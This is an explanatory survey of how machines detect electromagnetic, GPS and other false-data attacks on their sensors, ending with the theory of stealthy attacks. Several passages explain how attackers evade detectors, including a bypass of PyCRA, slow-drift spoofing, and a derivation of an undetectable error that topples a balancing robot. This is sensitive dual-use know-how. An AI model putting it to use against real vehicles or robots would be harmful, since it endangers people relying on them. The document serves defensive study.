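*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, by Youqian Zhang, Chunxi Yang and colleagues, uses covered pixels to detect interference that enters through the camera's cable. A CMOS chip exposes and reads its pixels row by row, and every row includes some covered pixels. Each row's exposure overlaps with the readout of the row before, so the researchers argue that a signal aimed at one row also disturbs the covered pixels in the next.

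In clean frames, the covered pixels had a mean of 15.9 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Interference raised the mean to 23.8 and the standard deviation to 40.4. Most covered pixels stayed near their normal level while a few became very bright, so the standard deviation and the maximum were better warning signs than the mean.

The simplest version of the test compares the covered pixels in each row with a threshold and flags the frame if any row exceeds it. With 16 covered columns the threshold came out at 21.69, just under four standard deviations above the normal level. (That is hard to reconcile with another figure in the study, an average of 50.5 for the brightest covered pixel in a clean frame, unless the 16 columns contained few such pixels or the test averaged each row first.)

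### How well the test works

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean frames. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of attacked frames that the detector catches against the share of clean frames that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames missed equals the share of clean frames flagged.

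With 16 covered columns, the AUC was 0.996 and the EER was 0.025. With a single column, the AUC was 0.958 and the EER was 0.108, and 32 columns were no better than 16. Checking a random 10% of the rows kept the AUC above 0.985, but checking only three or four rows lowered the AUC to 0.879 and raised the EER to 0.188.

The researchers then tried four camera chips, this time setting the threshold on the standard deviation of the covered pixels:

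| Chip | Covered columns | Threshold | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.026 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.596 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.829 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.729 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The test worked on all four chips, but each needed its own threshold. The researchers chose each threshold using the same frames on which they measured the error, so the test would probably do somewhat worse on a camera in service.

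An EER of 0.027 is also too high for an alarm that acts on single frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would flag a clean frame about 49 times a minute. Waiting for three flagged frames in a row would reduce this to about two false alarms an hour, if errors in successive frames were independent, and would delay a true alarm by about a tenth of a second.

The test itself takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. A neural network trained on the same task took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. It was perfectly accurate, but the researchers trained and tested it on 9,000 slices cut from only 90 images. Slices of the same image could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier than it is in practice.

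### The chance of slipping through

Let n be the noise in a covered pixel and N(x) the probability that the noise is at most x. To limit false alarms to a small share ε of rows, the designer chooses a threshold θ for which N(θ) = 1 − ε. (The study prints N(θ) = ε, apparently a slip, since a small ε would then put the threshold below almost every honest reading.)

An attack that adds δ changes the reading to n + δ. It raises no alarm if n + δ ≤ θ, which is the same as n ≤ θ − δ, and this has probability N(θ − δ). If the attacker has to alter r rows and the rows are independent, the probabilities multiply:

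P(no alarm) = N(θ − δ)^r

Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of going undetected in each row and needs to alter 50 rows, which a distant pedestrian might span. The chance of going undetected in all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

The same multiplication also raises the false alarm rate, because a clean frame has to pass in every row too. With ε at one in a thousand, 86% of clean frames with 1,944 rows would raise an alarm. To reduce that to 2.5%, the designer has to lower ε to about 13 in a million, which means raising the threshold θ to 4.2 standard deviations above the normal level if the noise follows a bell curve. The 0.9 in the example then corresponds to a shift of 2.9 standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation would pass 50 rows about 97% of the time. On this camera, a shift that small is 1.5 brightness levels, which would hardly change a picture. The test therefore protects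 well against strong injection but very little against weak injection.

The 0.5% figure also assumes that the rows are independent. The noise in different rows may be nearly independent, but the injected signal comes from one transmitter through one cable, so if it is weak in one row, it is probably weak in the others too. Suppose the coupling is weak half the time, when the signal has a 0.999 chance of escaping detection in each row, and strong half the time, when that chance is 0.8. The average chance per row is still about 0.9, but the chance of escaping detection in all 50 rows rises from 0.5% to 48%.

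The row-sampling results do not settle whether this happens. With five times as many rows, the measured EER fell from 18.8% to 8.4%. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate would have fallen to about 0.02% if the rows were independent, but the researchers reset the threshold each time, and more rows require a higher one. Independent, normally distributed noise with the same small shift in every row would give an EER of about 12% for 1% of the rows and 3% for all of them, close to the measured 8.4% and 2.5%. A mixture of strong and weak attacks could also produce similar figures.

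*Lightweight Detection* also multiplies the 2.7% chance of a miss in one frame across 30 frames, and puts the chance of fooling the detector for a full second at 0.027^30, or about 10^−47. This estimate is not credible, because a cable that picks up the signal weakly in one frame will probably do the same a thirtieth of a second later. If the missed frames come from attacks that are consistently weak, close to 2.7% of attacks would go undetected for the whole second.

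### Distance, and pixels covered by hand

The antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the camera. The disturbance in the covered pixels weakened with distance, and at 20 centimetres the researchers found neither coloured stripes in the picture nor a significant change in the covered pixels. They conclude that the test misses an attack only when it has no practical effect. Tests at low power support this, because the covered pixels changed even when the stripes were barely noticeable. But the researchers judged the effect by eye and did not run an object detector on images at the limit of what the test could detect.

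They also argue that distance itself does not matter, because any attack that disturbs the image will also disturb the covered pixels. This is plausible, but they could not test it at longer range because of local limits on radio emissions and their amplifier's limited power.

Another limit is that the experiments used ordinary pixels. Most commercial chips do not let users read the built-in covered pixels, so the researchers covered the normal image area with opaque material and used its raw values. The two kinds of pixel have the same structure, but the study does not show that they behave identically under interference. To use the built-in pixels, a manufacturer would have to run the test inside the camera or make their values available. The researchers report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed this is feasible.

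Finally, nobody tried to evade the test. The interference was a plain oscillation, sometimes shortened to a burst, and was never shaped to avoid the covered columns. The researchers say the method may not work on CCD chips, where attackers can target individual pixels. On other chips, the required timing is an obstacle. According to Jiang and colleagues, to synchronize with a device, attackers usually have to pick up its faint radio emissions, often from very close by.

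### Adding a dummy circuit

If a sensor has no covered pixels, the designer has to build a reference for it. An early proposal, in *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013), was to add a conductor that picks up the surrounding interference. *Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) went further with a matched dummy circuit, which is as vulnerable to interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured. In principle, the dummy's output estimates the bias, which the system can subtract from the real sensor's reading.

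Small differences in layout or filtering between the two circuits make the estimate less accurate, which can cause false alarms or missed attacks. Duplicating the circuits of a chip with millions of pixels is also impractical. Jiang and colleagues rate the robustness of reference conductors and redundant circuits as moderate, because a skilled attacker may keep the disturbance within the normal range. Such detectors also have trouble distinguishing an attack from ordinary radio noise.

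### Silencing a sensor that emits a signal

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders send out a signal and measure what comes back. They can create a moment with a known answer by going silent, because without an outgoing signal there should be no echo. (A robot can apply the same principle to other sensors by making a small movement whose effect on them it can predict.)

PyCRA, first published in 2015, is a defence that tests an active sensor against a known value. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes an extended version. The sensor multiplies its normal outgoing signal A(t) by a switch u(t), which is 1 most of the time and drops to 0 at random moments, typically for some milliseconds. Any signal that arrives during the silence must come from somewhere else, so an attacker who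 keeps transmitting is immediately exposed. An attacker who watches the emitter can stop too, but no physical device stops instantly, and the remaining signal still reveals the attack.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal disappeared in 2 milliseconds. PyCRA therefore predicts the fading signal with a model of the sensor and subtracts the prediction from the reading. It raises an alarm if the average squared difference exceeds a threshold. In the example, this test detected the attack during those 2 milliseconds, although the attacker's hardware was about 15 times faster than the sensor.

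Shoukry and colleagues built the system for a magnetic encoder, which measures wheel speed for a car's antilock brakes by sensing the teeth of a rotating metal ring. The silence can also show which part of a signal is false. If the reading contains two frequencies, one from the wheel and one from the attacker, only the wheel's frequency fades as the model predicts. The sensor can then ignore the other frequency and continue to measure speed.

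*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes a serious weakness in PyCRA. The outgoing signal reaches the attacker as well as the target, so the attacker can tell as soon as a silence starts. A digital sensor also reads its input only at intervals. If it takes a sample every 10 microseconds and the attacker can stop within 3, the attacker's signal can be gone before the first sample of the silence. PyCRA therefore needs the attacker's delay to be long enough for the sensor to detect, but physics guarantees only that the delay is more than zero. The researchers put PyCRA on a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

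The extended version of PyCRA, published a few months before this attack, included a measure against fast attackers. After each silence, the emitter returns at reduced strength for a random time, which Shoukry and colleagues call the confusion phase. The attacker has to detect this weak signal in noise before resuming, and cannot do so both quickly and reliably. Weakening the signal by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so a signal one third as strong takes nine times as long to detect. An attacker who resumes too early in 1% of silences has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 silences.

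But this mainly protects the end of the silence, whereas Shin and colleagues exploited its beginning, when the signal drops from full strength and is easy for an attacker to follow. An attacker who stops quickly and waits long before resuming loses some influence over the readings but can still avoid detection. Faster sampling would address the weakness more directly, at least until the attacker gets faster equipment.

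### Switching off a sensor that only listens

A thermometer or a microphone has no emitter to switch off, but the system can switch off the sensor's power. The reading should then fall to a known level, usually zero volts. *Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems* (Zhang and Rasmussen, 2020) uses this as a test by switching the sensor on and off in a secret pattern. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2022), describes the method in full.

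The controller generates a random string of n bits for each measurement. Each bit sets the order of one pair of readings, either on then off or off then on. Without an attack, every "off" reading is at the known level, and every "on" reading is the same if the measured quantity has not changed. To pass the test, an attacker has to raise all the "on" readings equally and leave all the "off" readings unchanged. The attacker therefore has to guess the order of all n pairs, and the probability of guessing correctly is 1/2ⁿ.

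In the thermometer experiment, interference raised a room temperature reading of about 25 °C to about 38 °C. During the test, the "off" readings, which should have been zero volts, rose to a level corresponding to 27.4 °C. The system detected the attack in all 100 measurements. Zhang then used recorded data from the earlier runs to simulate an attacker who guessed a four-bit pattern by tossing a coin. The test caught 93 of 100 attempts, close to the theoretical rate of 93.75%. A microphone version also detected every attack, and neither version raised a false alarm.

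Longer patterns are safer but slower. The thermometer processed 20 pairs a second, so a four-bit measurement took 0.2 seconds and a 128-bit one would take 6.4. A delay of 6.4 seconds is acceptable for room temperature but not for a gyroscope. If the measured quantity changes during the pattern, unequal "on" readings no longer prove an attack, and an attacker who alters only k readings escapes detection with probability 1/2ᵏ. A single altered reading has an even chance of passing, although software may still reject it as an implausible spike.

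Interference often becomes a steady error in the amplifier, so switching off the amplifier along with the sensor would remove the error from the readings meant to reveal it. A sensor that needs no power requires a switch within a few millimetres of its output, because a long wire between them can pick up interference that disappears from the reading whenever the switch opens.

Zhang argues that this method survives the attack on PyCRA. The analysis already assumes an attacker who knows the exact timing, and that attacker still has to guess whether the sensor is on or off. The argument holds only if the attacker cannot observe that state. PyCRA broadcasts its state through the emitter, whereas this method switches the sensor over an internal wire that radiates very little. An attacker who could read those faint emissions would have plenty of time to react, because the thermometer stays in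 each state for 25 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues rate such authentication methods as moderately robust, because the methods force an attacker to imitate normal behaviour most of the time but may not prevent a few well-chosen false readings.

### How much an alarm says about the damage

Detecting interference in a reference channel does not show how large the measurement error is. In the camera tests, the standard deviation of the covered pixels fell as the interference burst shortened from a whole frame to about 60% of one. It then rose for shorter bursts, which hit fewer rows but disturbed them more. The standard deviation can therefore be high when only a small part of the picture is damaged. Dummy circuits come closest to measuring the error, to the extent that they match the real sensor.

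The alarm also does not show whether the machine's decision was affected, because that depends on the software that uses the reading. In the street-scene experiment, for example, the coloured bands reduced recall far more for the small object detectors than for the larger ones, but a covered-pixel test would have given the same warning for all six.

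## Testing a reading against a prediction

A machine can usually predict roughly what a sensor's next reading should be and compare the reading with that prediction. This check needs neither covered pixels, which most sensors lack, nor an emitter to switch off, which a satellite receiver lacks. A drone flying north at 10 metres per second should be about a metre further north a tenth of a second later. If its satellite receiver instead reports a position 15 metres to the east, either the receiver or the prediction is wrong.

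In symbols, the residual is the reading y minus its predicted value ŷ:

r = y − ŷ

Replacing y with h(x) + v + b, the sum of the true value, the noise and the bias, gives:

r = b + v + (h(x) − ŷ)

The residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction, includes the bias in the sensor's own units. A covered pixel cannot provide that value. The residual also includes noise and prediction error, and a single residual does not show how much each of the three contributes.

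### Two standard tests

The chi-square test judges each moment separately. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe it for a machine whose predictions come from a Kalman filter. With several sensors, r is a list of residuals, and the test combines them into one number:

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each residual normally varies and how closely the residuals vary together. The detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. For a single sensor with standard deviation σ, z is r²/σ². If the noise follows a bell curve, z follows the chi-square distribution, which gives the threshold for any false alarm rate. For one sensor and a rate of 0.1%, the residual has to be more than 3.3 standard deviations from zero to raise an alarm.

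The covariance matters when sensors normally agree. Suppose the residuals of two gyroscopes have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation too high, z is about 1, which is unremarkable. If one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, z is 20, above the 0.1% threshold of 13.8 for two sensors.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time:

S ← max(0, S + |r| − d)

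The CUSUM detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. The allowance d has to be larger than the average size of the residual when there is no attack, or S would climb to the threshold anyway. Murguia and Ruths accumulate z instead of |r|, but the principle is the same. According to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), no exact formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, but designers can approximate it as closely as they like.

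The chi-square test is better than CUSUM at catching brief, large errors, but worse at catching small, lasting ones. For example, suppose a gyroscope's residual has a standard deviation of 1° per second and is checked 50 times a second, with a CUSUM allowance of 1° per second and both tests set to a 0.1% false alarm rate. A single error of 4° per second triggers the chi-square test about three times in four. It adds only about 3 to the CUSUM total, which usually falls back over the next readings without triggering an alarm.

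CUSUM, however, detects a steady bias of 1° per second faster than the chi-square test. Each reading has a 1.1% chance of triggering the chi-square test, so detection takes 91 checks on average, or nearly two seconds. CUSUM takes roughly 25 checks, or half a second.

### What a 0.1% false alarm rate means

A machine that checks its readings 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, it has 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds on average, which is too often for a drone to land at every alarm and still complete its flight.

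Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours means lowering the rate to one in 18 million checks. If the noise follows a bell curve, this raises the chi-square threshold from 3.3 to 5.4 standard deviations. The chi-square test then takes more than an hour to detect the gyroscope bias of 1° per second that it previously detected in nearly two seconds. At the same false alarm rate, CUSUM detects this bias in only about two seconds, because a lasting error keeps adding to its total while ordinary noise mostly cancels out.

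These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model is correct and that residuals are independent when there is no attack. A gust of wind can enlarge every residual for several seconds, and CUSUM adds these up just as it would during an attack.

### From control invariants to SAVIOR

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, applied physical prediction to eleven vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. They sent each vehicle on training missions, recorded its commands and movements, and fitted the coefficients of a set of linear equations to the recordings, a process called system identification. They called the equations control invariants because the equations combine the laws of motion with the vehicle's own control algorithm.

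Choi and colleagues then inserted a check into the vehicle's compiled control software, without needing the source code. In each control cycle, the check predicted quantities such as the roll angle and squared the difference between each prediction and the observed value. It averaged these squares over a time window so that a brief disturbance would not cause an alarm, and started again when the window ended. They reported no false alarms in normal operation and a slowdown of less than 2.3%.

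Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, identified two weaknesses in this method. One is that a drone's motion isn't linear. The upward acceleration of a four-rotor drone is

(thrust / mass) × cos(roll) × cos(pitch) − g

where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the drone tilts by 30° without adding thrust, its lift falls by 13%, and it starts to accelerate downwards at 1.3 m/s². A linear model fitted around level flight predicts no change at all. The designer has to set the threshold high enough to tolerate such errors, which also leaves more room for an attacker.

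The detector's other weakness is that it resets its total after each window. A weak attack may not build up enough error before the reset, so the detector can take a long time to notice it or miss it entirely.

SAVIOR uses twelve nonlinear equations for a four-rotor drone and a simpler set for a car. The form of these equations is already known, so system identification only has to find constants such as mass, moments of inertia and propeller thrust. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, predicts the next readings, and a CUSUM for each sensor accumulates the residuals.

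In one test, SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds. In another, the researchers replaced the camera image of a small line-following car, which shifted the apparent line on the ground by half a metre. SAVIOR detected the change after 0.1 seconds. It also detected nearly all gyroscope bias attacks on the drone with a false alarm rate below 2%. The 2018 method had a false alarm rate of about 40% when set to catch nearly all of the same attacks.

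This is consistent with the zero false alarms Choi and colleagues reported, because they set their threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, while Quinonez and colleagues lowered it until the method caught almost every attack. The comparison still favours SAVIOR, although its designers ran both methods themselves. They also created every attack in software rather than with sound or radio, so the results apply to the error, not to any particular way of causing it.

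The meaning of a 2% false alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per flight or per check. If it were per flight, one honest flight in 50 would have an alarm. If it were per check, a system making 50 checks a second would raise 3,600 alarms an hour.

### Does a wrong reading break the laws of physics?

Akowuah and Kong, who surveyed such detectors for autonomous vehicles, define a physical invariant as a property that always holds in a physical system. This suggests an appealing argument, that a wrong reading breaks physics and so physics will reveal it. Written out in full, the argument has several premises:

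1. The machine's motion obeys the laws of physics.
2. The model predicts every honest reading to within a known margin.
3. The prediction does not depend on the false reading.
4. A false reading falls outside the margin.
5. Therefore, an alarm for readings outside the margin will sound for every false reading and for no honest one.

The first premise is true, but it is about the machine rather than the model, and every real model leaves something out. Quinonez and colleagues point out that if a model could predict a machine's motion exactly, the machine would not need sensors.

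Legitimate disturbances such as wind can push correct readings outside the margin. A drone holding its position in a steady wind has to lean into it. A model without wind predicts that a 5° lean will accelerate the drone sideways at about 0.9 m/s², but the drone stays where it is, so the residual is large even though the readings are correct. In simulation, a gust made SAVIOR raise false alarms. The real drone's test flights had no significant wind, so the researchers could not check this on hardware. Adding a wind sensor and a wind term to the equations removed the false alarms in simulation, but an attacker can interfere with that sensor too.

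False readings that cause slow drift can stay within the margin. A gyroscope bias of 0.5° per second is below a tolerance of 1° per second, but it shifts the heading estimate by 30° in a minute if nothing else corrects it. CUSUM may not help. With the noise in the earlier example, this bias raises the average size of the residual from about 0.8 to 0.9° per second, which is still below the allowance, so S does not tend to grow. On one four-legged robot, a simple deviation detector never fired.

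A false reading of this kind is physically possible, because a machine could turn at half a degree per second. It conflicts only with other sensors' readings, and the conflict is small at each moment. Comparing the heading with a compass would reveal the error once it had built up, provided the compass is accurate and free of interference.

Slow drift can also break the assumption that the prediction is independent of the false reading, because the Kalman filter uses each reading to make its next prediction. Suppose a filter moves its position estimate a tenth of the way towards each new satellite reading, five times a second, while the drone hovers. If the false position moves away at 0.5 metres per second, each new reading adds 0.1 metres of error. The residual settles at 1 metre, because a tenth of that is 0.1 metres, so each correction matches the error added by the next reading. After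 a minute the estimated position is wrong by about 30 metres, but the residual is still 1 metre. An accelerometer helps little here because motion at constant speed involves no acceleration.

Austin Albright of Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that in freight tracking too, "everything still appears to move as you expect" under spoofing (Help Net Security, *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks*, 2026). The laboratory's detector therefore looks for signs of forgery in the radio signals rather than for implausible movements.

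Allowing a wider margin between a reading and its prediction reduces false alarms from wind, but it also lets more slow drift go undetected. A better model reduces both problems, but some prediction error always remains, and an attacker can craft false readings that stay within it.

### A detector with guarantees

Most published detectors come with test results but no proof of how often they will be wrong. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) proves limits on how often its detector raises false alarms or misses attacks. The detector compares the latest reading with a weighted average of the readings just before it, after correcting for how the system should have moved. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold that the designer can calculate from a formula. The designer needs a model of the system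 and an upper limit on the size of the noise, but does not need to know the noise's exact distribution or what the attacker will do.

In simulations, the detector performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM test that used a watermark, a secret signal added to the commands so that the test can check the readings for its effect.

The proof on false alarms applies only to linear systems under intermittent attack, and the proof on missed attacks applies only to false signals above a minimum energy. A small bias in every reading is not intermittent and has too little energy, so neither proof covers slow drift.

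### Predictors that learn from data

Textbooks give the equations for a four-rotor drone, but usually not for a particular chemical plant or assembly line. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, point out that writing such equations is difficult and slow, while these systems produce plenty of recorded data. A neural network can learn to make predictions from these recordings.

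A sequence model predicts the next reading from the last few seconds of readings and commands. Engineers train it on recordings of normal operation to minimize its average prediction error. They then run it on other normal recordings and set a threshold above, for example, 99.9% of its errors. In operation, the difference between the sensor's reading and the model's prediction can be used in a chi-square or CUSUM test like any other residual.

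An autoencoder compresses a stretch of data, perhaps a hundred readings, into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original, without predicting future readings. It can rebuild the data well only by using patterns in normal data, such as a pressure that always rises with a temperature. If a false reading breaks such a pattern, the rebuilt version differs from the original, and the size of the difference is the warning sign.

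Neither method needs examples of attacks, and both can find relationships that no engineer wrote down. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) uses a network in which the relationships between a drone's sensors can change during the flight. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, Inderscience (2026), the network also examines the frequencies in each signal to detect vibrations, and has a separate part that looks for slow trends.

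*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a detector for drones steered by a learned policy. The detector tracks the policy's value estimates, which are its forecasts of how well the rest of the flight will go, and looks for a sudden change in their pattern. A real change in the surroundings could presumably alter these estimates too.

#### Unfamiliar but honest data

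A large error from a learned predictor means that the data is unlike the training data, but the data may still be correct. A heavier load, a new flying site or a worn propeller can produce accurate readings of a kind the network was not trained on. Hu and colleagues note that sensors in real plants also drift with age, so normal data gradually diverges from the original training data. Retraining on recent data helps, but if a slow attack is already under way, the network may learn it as normal.

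Quinonez and colleagues make a related objection to neural networks for drones. A network can learn movements that the real drone cannot make, and its alarms show little about what went wrong. An alarm from a physical equation at least shows which quantity departed from its expected value.

Learned detectors can also fail when the attack is new. EINPresswire's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release on research at China's National University of Defense Technology, reports that learned detectors of satellite spoofing can drop to around 50% accuracy in unfamiliar scenarios. That is no better than guessing if genuine and false signals are equally common.

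To address this, the researchers added physics to the training. A receiver can measure distance from a satellite signal in two ways, from the timing of a code and from the phase of the underlying wave, and in a genuine signal the two stay consistent. The researchers penalized the network during training whenever its answers conflicted with this rule. It averaged more than 98% accuracy in familiar scenarios and kept at least 92.7% of its accuracy in ten unfamiliar ones. A traditional detector that applied the same rule without a neural network did worst of the methods they compared. Evidently, a detector also needs a good way to judge noisy departures from the rule.

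*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) combines the two approaches differently, using a physical model to calculate the residuals and a network to classify them. This method did better than CUSUM and other standard tests on most measures. The gain is plausible because CUSUM uses only the size of the residuals, while a network can also learn their typical shape under attack.

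#### Inputs made to fool the network

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate its error for any false reading before sending it, and so can search for harmful readings that keep the error below the threshold. Autoencoders also sometimes accurately reconstruct patterns that were never in their training data, so a false reading that follows such a pattern raises no alarm.

Hu and colleagues used automated attacks to improve a detector. One program searched for varied ways to push a system into an unsafe state, and the detector learned from the cases it had judged wrongly. They repeated this on a simulated chemical plant and on a real robot arm that stacked plastic blocks, with more than 600 attacks in total. In the final tests, the detector caught 89 of 103 attacks on the plant and 38 of 44 on the arm, 86% in each case. Its detection rate on the arm was nearly three times that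 of the best competing method.

The detector still missed about one attack in seven, even though the attacking program was searching for unsafe states and not specifically for readings the detector would miss. An attacker who targeted the detector would probably evade it more often. The attacks also went through the network connections between devices, where a program can set exact values. This is much harder with radio interference.

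### Tests on real flights and drives

Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues at East Texas A&M University tested learned detectors on a public dataset of 96 real drone flights. The satellite signals were genuine in 42 flights. In the other 54, a controlled spoofing attack gave the drone either one fixed false location or false coordinates that changed over time. Harrison (2026) describes the study for the university in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*.

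The detectors used only data about the drone's movement, not satellite data. Jinoh Kim, who leads the project, compares this to dead reckoning, in which a navigator works out a position from speed, direction and time. A detector that does not receive the reported position cannot compare it directly with the movement. It probably detects the course corrections that the drone makes in response to a false position. If so, a false position that drifts slowly enough to cause only gentle corrections would be harder to detect.

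The researchers compared eight models on short stretches of flight data. The best were pretrained on large collections of other time series, and the researchers trained only an added classifier to separate normal stretches from abnormal ones. This method requires examples of attacks, unlike a predictor trained only on normal data. With only ten consecutive readings, Chronos, one of the pretrained models, scored 97.5% on a measure that balances the share of abnormal stretches caught against the share of alarms that are correct.

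This is a strong result for so little data, and the test was fairer than many. The team set aside 22 whole flights, so pieces of the same flight could not be in both the training and test sets. But with only 22 flights, even a detector that made no mistakes in the test could still fail on about one flight in eight, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The score also doesn't show how well the detector would perform when attacks are rare. Suppose it misses 2.5% of abnormal stretches and wrongly flags 2.5% of normal ones, which would fit the score if both kinds were equally common in the test. If it checked once a second, it would raise 90 false alarms in every hour without an attack. If one flight hour in a thousand were under attack, only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, unless the errors come in clusters. The researchers have so far tested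 the detector only on recorded flights and plan to run it next on a drone in the air.

Data on gradual attacks is even scarcer. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests on real driving data, but some of the normal and spoofed readings come from separate recording sessions, so a network could do well by learning to tell the sessions apart. One continuous drive includes the start of spoofing, but only twice, so the paper presents its detection delays as illustrations and not as reliable averages.

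Collections of ordinary flights can help measure false alarms. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) provides 1,396 real drone flight logs, covering more than 52 hours of indoor and outdoor flying. The logs include natural faults in position, altitude and electronics, but no artificial ones. This is still too little flying to establish a very low false alarm rate. If a detector raised no false alarms in 52 hours of ordinary flight, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 17 hours, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 hours would take about 300 hours of ordinary flight without a false alarm.

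## False readings that no detector can reliably catch

Better models and more flight data improve a detector only so far. If an attacker can make a machine's readings look the same as they would without an attack, no detector that uses only those readings can distinguish the two cases. Engineers call such an attack stealthy, and probability theory shows that any detector's performance against it is severely limited.

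### Measuring stealth without choosing a detector

A chi-square test, a CUSUM test and a neural network work differently, but each takes the record of readings so far and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let P be the probability distribution of records without an attack, and Q the distribution under attack. If A is the set of records that raise an alarm, the false alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). (These rates count whole records, such as flights, rather than single checks.)

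A detector that ignores the readings and raises alarms at random has equal detection and false alarm rates, so a detector does better than chance only if its detection rate is higher than its false alarm rate. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can achieve this. They call it ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε, however long the attack lasts.

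The largest possible difference is the total variation between P and Q, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible records r and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

The best detector reaches this limit by raising an alarm for exactly those records that are more probable under attack than without one. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 3%, no detector can catch more than 13% of attacks.

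Total variation is hard to calculate for long records, so engineers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

KL = Σ Q(r) ln(Q(r)/P(r))

KL is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. A result called Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For example, a KL of 0.02 gives √0.01 = 0.1, so no detector can be more than 10 percentage points better than guessing. Khazraei and colleagues use another bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)). It is looser here, at 14 points, but tighter when KL is above about 1.6.

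KL is convenient because it adds up over time. Suppose a sensor's noise follows a bell curve and an attacker adds a constant bias of 0.2 standard deviations. The KL for a single reading is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, and the best detector is 8 points better than guessing, slightly below Pinsker's limit. After 100 independent readings, KL is 2 and the best detector is 68 points better than guessing. A constant bias like this is therefore stealthy only for a while, and a lasting attack has to keep its total KL small to stay hidden.

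Some definitions of stealth do not require the KL divergence to stay bounded. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out that under one of them it can keep growing, so a long enough record may reveal the attack. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short records, although Pinsker's inequality still holds for them.

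### How a hidden error can grow

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, such as the tilt of a balancing robot:

x′ = ax + u + w

Here x′ is the tilt at the next step, u is the effect of the controller's action, and w is a small random disturbance. Without control, the tilt grows if the constant a is above 1, which makes the machine unstable, and shrinks if a is below 1.

The attacker subtracts a hidden error s from the true value, so the controller receives e = x − s. At every step the attacker multiplies s by a, so s′ = as. The next false reading is then

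e′ = x′ − s′ = (ax + u + w) − as = a(x − s) + u + w = ae + u + w

This is the machine's equation with e in place of x. The false readings respond to the controller's actions exactly as accurate readings would, and the controller keeps them near zero. But the true tilt is e + s, so it grows with s.

If a = 1.1 and s starts at 0.01, the hidden error passes 1 after 49 steps. The robot falls over without a push from the attacker, while the false readings keep the controller from correcting the fall. If a = 0.9, the same error shrinks to 0.00005 in 50 steps and does no harm.

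The only irregularity is the initial 0.01 jump in the reading. If the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 0.05, this jump is 0.2 standard deviations and has a KL of 0.02. Every later reading has the distribution given by the honest equation, so the total KL stays at 0.02. No detector can be more than 10 percentage points better than guessing, even after the robot has fallen. An attacker who starts with half the error cuts the KL to a quarter and needs only about seven more steps to make the robot fall. Ordinary sensor noise does not help the detector, because it only makes the initial jump harder to detect.

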